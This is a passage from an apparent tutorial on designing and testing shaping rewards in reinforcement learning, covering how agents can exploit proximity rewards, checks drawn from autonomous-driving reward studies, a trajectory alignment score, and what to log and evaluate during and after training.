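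On the detour, the agent walks five squares, goes back three (to open a door, for example), and then walks to the goal. The lingering and rocking agents walk to the square beside the goal, then linger or rock forever. Bold marks a failure that scores higher than at least one successful run.

| Behavior | Outcome only | Proximity | Signed | One-sided | Best-so-far | Capped proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
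| Straight to the goal | 9.14 | 9.32 | 13.92 | 13.92 | 13.92 | 9.32 |
| Detour, then the goal | 8.60 | 8.77 | 13.20 | 14.62 | 13.25 | 8.77 |
| Linger beside the goal | 0 | **18.45** | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 1.76 |
| Rock beside the goal | 0 | **9.27** | 4.09 | **27.05** | 4.32 | 1.69 |
| Stand still at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour is worth including in the test even though it reaches the goal. Under the proximity reward, rocking gives a higher return than the detour, so an agent that needs the detour to reach the goal would do better by rocking instead. Under the one-sided reward, the detour gives a higher return than the direct route because the agent is rewarded twice for the same three squares. An agent that can raise its return by taking a longer route can probably raise it further by never reaching the goal.

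Even if every failure in the table earns less than the intended behavior, an unlisted behavior may earn more. For example, under the capped reward, an agent that waits nine steps beside the goal and then finishes gets 10.11, more than the 9.32 for finishing at once. The table has no row for this behavior. To find such cases, the designer can ask how an agent would collect as much shaping reward as possible, and add that behavior to the table.

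Repeating the calculation with the outcome reward set to zero also helps, because an agent that has never reached the goal has had no chance to learn from that reward. The signed and best-so-far rewards still favor walking to the goal, but the capped reward now favors lingering (1.76 against 0.18), so the agent may linger until it first reaches the goal by accident.

The figures should include any change the learning algorithm makes to the reward. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a car that loses 1,000,000 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching its destination. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision becomes the same size as the reward for arriving.

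### Compare the returns with people's preferences

In the corridor, the failures are obvious. In other tasks, the designer may have to ask people which of two runs they prefer, then check that the preferred run has the higher return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) included this among eight checks they applied to 19 published papers on training cars by reinforcement learning.

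They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. But suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash, as in an example from Knox's slides. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes gets 3, while the parked car gets 0. Of the nine published rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crashing car the higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

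A related check measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. The designer finds the probability of success, p, at which a risky attempt has the same expected return as a safe alternative:

return if safe = p × return if successful + (1 − p) × return if failed.

If arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, the break-even probability of arriving, p, is 5/6, so driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in seven. On a 10 km route, with crashes halfway, the break-even point is one crash every 55 km. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

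A realistic crash penalty could teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to the realistic value as the agent improves. The designer still specifies a fixed value for how bad a crash is, and treats the smaller early penalty as temporary shaping.

Their other checks concern how the designer built and described the reward:

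- Shaping should be separate from the reward for outcomes. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and none of the eight examined closely described the two separately.
- The reward should cover every outcome that matters, and count each one only once. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both charge for the same dent.
- Tuning the reward until the agent behaves well is a warning sign, as is an incomplete description of the task. Only one of ten papers fully specified the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

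In the remaining check, the designer looks for loopholes by taking a recorded run in which the agent did something odd, changing it just enough to remove that behavior, and comparing the two returns. In the corridor with the capped reward, removing the nine-step wait lowers the return from 10.11 to 9.32, so the reward encourages the wait.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent with it and revises it. One of them, CARD, automatically tests each new reward on successful and failed runs saved from earlier rounds. It skips training with any reward that doesn't score the successes above the failures.

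### Turn the comparisons into a score

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turn these comparisons into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs where the reward's ranking matches the person's minus the number where it doesn't, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

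The behaviors in the table give seven clear preferences. Each success is better than each of the three failures, and the direct route is better than the detour. The proximity and one-sided rewards each get four pairs right and three wrong, for a score of 0.14. The signed, best-so-far and capped rewards all score 1. The capped reward's score is too high, again because the table leaves out the agent that waits and then finishes.

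The score therefore depends on having varied examples, but a few may be enough. In a small gridworld, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 varied runs closely tracked scores from 1,200. The compared runs should start from the same state, because potential-based shaping can otherwise change how they rank. Even then, the score can't show which of two rewards an agent will learn from faster.

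Two small studies suggest that the score helps designers. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards, and picked the one that produced better agents 93 percent of the time with the score and 65 percent without it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 the harder task of setting eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of trials when the designer had seen the score, and 20 percent otherwise. The size of that difference is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Designers with the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

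### Test the components together

Reward terms that look sensible separately can cancel when an agent receives them together. Nair and Karim (2026), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, describe a clear case. They trained five game characters to fight a computer-controlled opponent. On every step, each character received a proximity reward of

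0.01 × (1 − d/D),

where d is its distance from the opponent and D is 42.43, the length of the arena's diagonal. The characters also had to learn four tactics, each with its own shaping reward. For the retreat tactic, this reward grew with distance, in proportion to d/D.

Nair and Karim later halved the retreat coefficient to 0.005, which implies that it was originally 0.01. With the original coefficient, the two rewards added up to 0.01 at any distance, so approaching the opponent earned nothing extra. A separate penalty for coming within 8 units made keeping away the better choice.

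One of the three opponents ran away whenever a character came near. When characters with the retreat tactic faced this opponent, both sides backed away instead of fighting, and the characters kept collecting shaping reward. Training collapsed after about 1.6 million steps.

A table of hand-written behaviors could have exposed this failure, but only if it included a row where both agents back away, because backing away from an opponent that attacks is a reasonable way to survive. With four tactics and three opponents, the designer has 12 combinations to check.

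Nair and Karim halved the coefficient and also stopped assigning the retreat tactic against the two opponents that sometimes retreat. The second run did not collapse. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

### Retest a reward after tuning it

Most designers find their rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and try again. In the 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92 percent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. Such a reward can overfit, meaning it works well with the algorithm used to tune it but badly with others.

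One study trained agents in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agents' task was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but they could eat only when they weren't thirsty. The study used 5,196 different rewards and ranked them by how well the agents trained on them did at this task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 changed the ranking almost completely, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Changing the learning rate had a similar effect.

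The choice of algorithm mattered too. With one reward, agents trained with DDQN spent a total of 232,055 steps not hungry over 5,000 episodes, while agents trained with A2C spent 107.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to design a reward for this task. Of the 22 whose results allowed the comparison, 15 submitted a reward that did much worse with at least one standard algorithm than another they had already tried. More than half of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one arrangement of food and water.

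These rewards were wrong mainly because designers judged each state separately and did not add up the rewards over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because this was better than being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to loiter at the water and drink forever. Writing out that behavior and adding up its rewards would have revealed the problem before training.

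The study used only one simple environment, so the amount of overfitting may differ elsewhere. Still, a designer who has tuned a reward should retest it with another algorithm, another discount factor and a changed layout. If the reward fails, they should be careful about using it to compare algorithms, since the tuning may have favored one of them.

### What to log during training

The total training reward can be misleading because it may rise when an agent switches from finishing the task to loitering. Knox recommends keeping the shaping in a separate function and plotting the outcome return beside the shaped return. If the shaped return keeps rising while the outcome return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping.

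The success rate, episode length, share of time spent near the goal, and share of the cap used also help identify the cause. If the shaping has several terms, the designer should log each one separately.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping return and time near the goal rise while success falls | Lingering pays more than finishing | Use signed progress, or cap the proximity reward |
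| Shaping return exceeds the limit set by the formula | Farming, per-step clipping, or a record that resets without a success | Charge for retreat, stop clipping, or fix the reset |
| Success is high, but episodes are long and the agent uses the whole cap | The agent empties the budget before finishing | Make each payment smaller than the cost of a step's delay |
| The cap runs out early and the agent stays where it is | The agent can't tell that the budget is empty | Show the remaining budget to the agent, or at least to its critic |
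| The agent stops near the goal, earns nothing there and seldom tries the last step | A failed attempt costs too much | Raise the outcome reward, or use potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero |
| The agent repeatedly stops at the same place, far from the goal | The distance measure leads to a dead end | Use path length or subtasks |
| The agent hardly leaves the start | Penalties for moving outweigh early rewards | Reduce the penalties, or add them later |
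| Episodes end early in failure | Step costs or negative potentials make any ending attractive | Reduce the step cost, or raise the potentials |

These are starting points for an investigation, since different faults can produce similar logs. An agent that spends most of its time near the goal may be collecting shaping reward there, may have an empty budget, or may be unable to complete the last step. If its shaping return is still rising, it is collecting shaping reward. Otherwise, the designer can start some episodes beside the goal with a full budget and watch what the agent does.

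A program can easily catch some errors. Without discounting, for example, the signed rewards in each episode must add up to the reward for the net reduction in distance. Any other total means that the code has a bug or that something is changing the reward before the designer records it.

Averages can also hide a problem. Suppose half the episodes go straight to the goal, with an undiscounted shaping return of 0.2, and the other half linger until a 100-step limit, with a return of 18.4. The average is 9.3, which describes neither group. Logging successes and failures separately avoids this.

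Episode length is particularly hard to interpret without the success rate. Nair and Karim compared their characters with and without a language model choosing the tactics. Against an opponent that ran away, the language model shortened the average fight from 78 to 70 seconds and raised the characters' win rate slightly, from 90 to 93 percent. Against an aggressive opponent, it shortened the average fight from 78 to 67 seconds, but the characters won only 8 percent of fights with or without it. Most of the shorter fights were quick wins in the first case and quick defeats in the second.

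### Judge the finished agent by its outcomes

The shaping reward helps the agent learn, so it should not count toward the final result. The designer should run the trained policy without further learning and record how often it succeeds, how long it takes and what damage it does.

Shaped returns also can't be compared between agents trained with different rewards. Nair and Karim's characters ended training with an average reward of 56.0 if they trained without the tactics and 44.7 if they trained with them. But against the most varied opponent, the characters trained with tactics won 24 percent of their fights when the language model chose the tactics, while those trained without them won 11 percent.

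The shaped return still helps explain a poor result. If an agent has a high shaped return but a low success rate, the reward is probably at fault. If both are low, the agent may not have learned enough. Knox and colleagues found that most of the driving papers they examined closely did not report returns, so readers could not tell whether a car crashed often because of its reward or its training.

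Designers must also choose which saved copy of the policy to keep. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeping the copy with the highest return under its own training reward was one of four design choices, out of 30 tested, that clearly helped. This rule makes sense when copies with higher returns also perform better. With the corridor's proximity reward, it would select the copy that loitered most, so a designer who can measure success should select by success instead.

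The measure of success also needs testing. The same paper examined 67 policies for simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backward or rocked in place scored about as well. Only two people rated the policies, but the hand-written ones show clearly that the benchmark gives high scores to unintended movement. A designer can test any outcome measure in the same way.

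### What removing the shaping can show

Switching off the shaping during the final evaluation doesn't change what the agent does, because the reward is not normally one of its inputs. The designer can learn more by continuing training for a while with the outcome reward alone.

If the agent spends less time near the goal and succeeds more often after further training without the shaping, the shaping was probably hurting its performance. To confirm this, the designer should train a second copy for the same number of steps with the shaping still on, since the extra training alone might have improved the agent.

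If nothing changes, the agent may already have a good policy, or it may be stuck. An agent that stays beside the goal without reaching it gets zero reward on every step once the shaping is gone, so it has nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance. In the corridor, an agent that takes a random action 1 percent of the time, with a third of those actions going forward, would need about 300 steps to reach the goal. If the last step were a difficult maneuver, the agent might never complete it.

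A fall in performance is also ambiguous. The agent may have needed the shaping to keep a skill that the outcome reward is too rare to maintain. But the fall may also be temporary, because the critic's estimates still include the shaping reward and will be wrong until it adjusts. In the corridor with signed progress, the return for walking straight to the goal drops from 13.9 to 9.1 when the shaping stops, although the agent takes the same path. The designer should wait for the critic to adjust before drawing a conclusion.

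Removing the shaping also can't show whether it was useful. To test that, the designer has to train other agents from the start with only the outcome reward, give them the same amount of training, and compare how often they succeed with how often the agents trained with shaping do.
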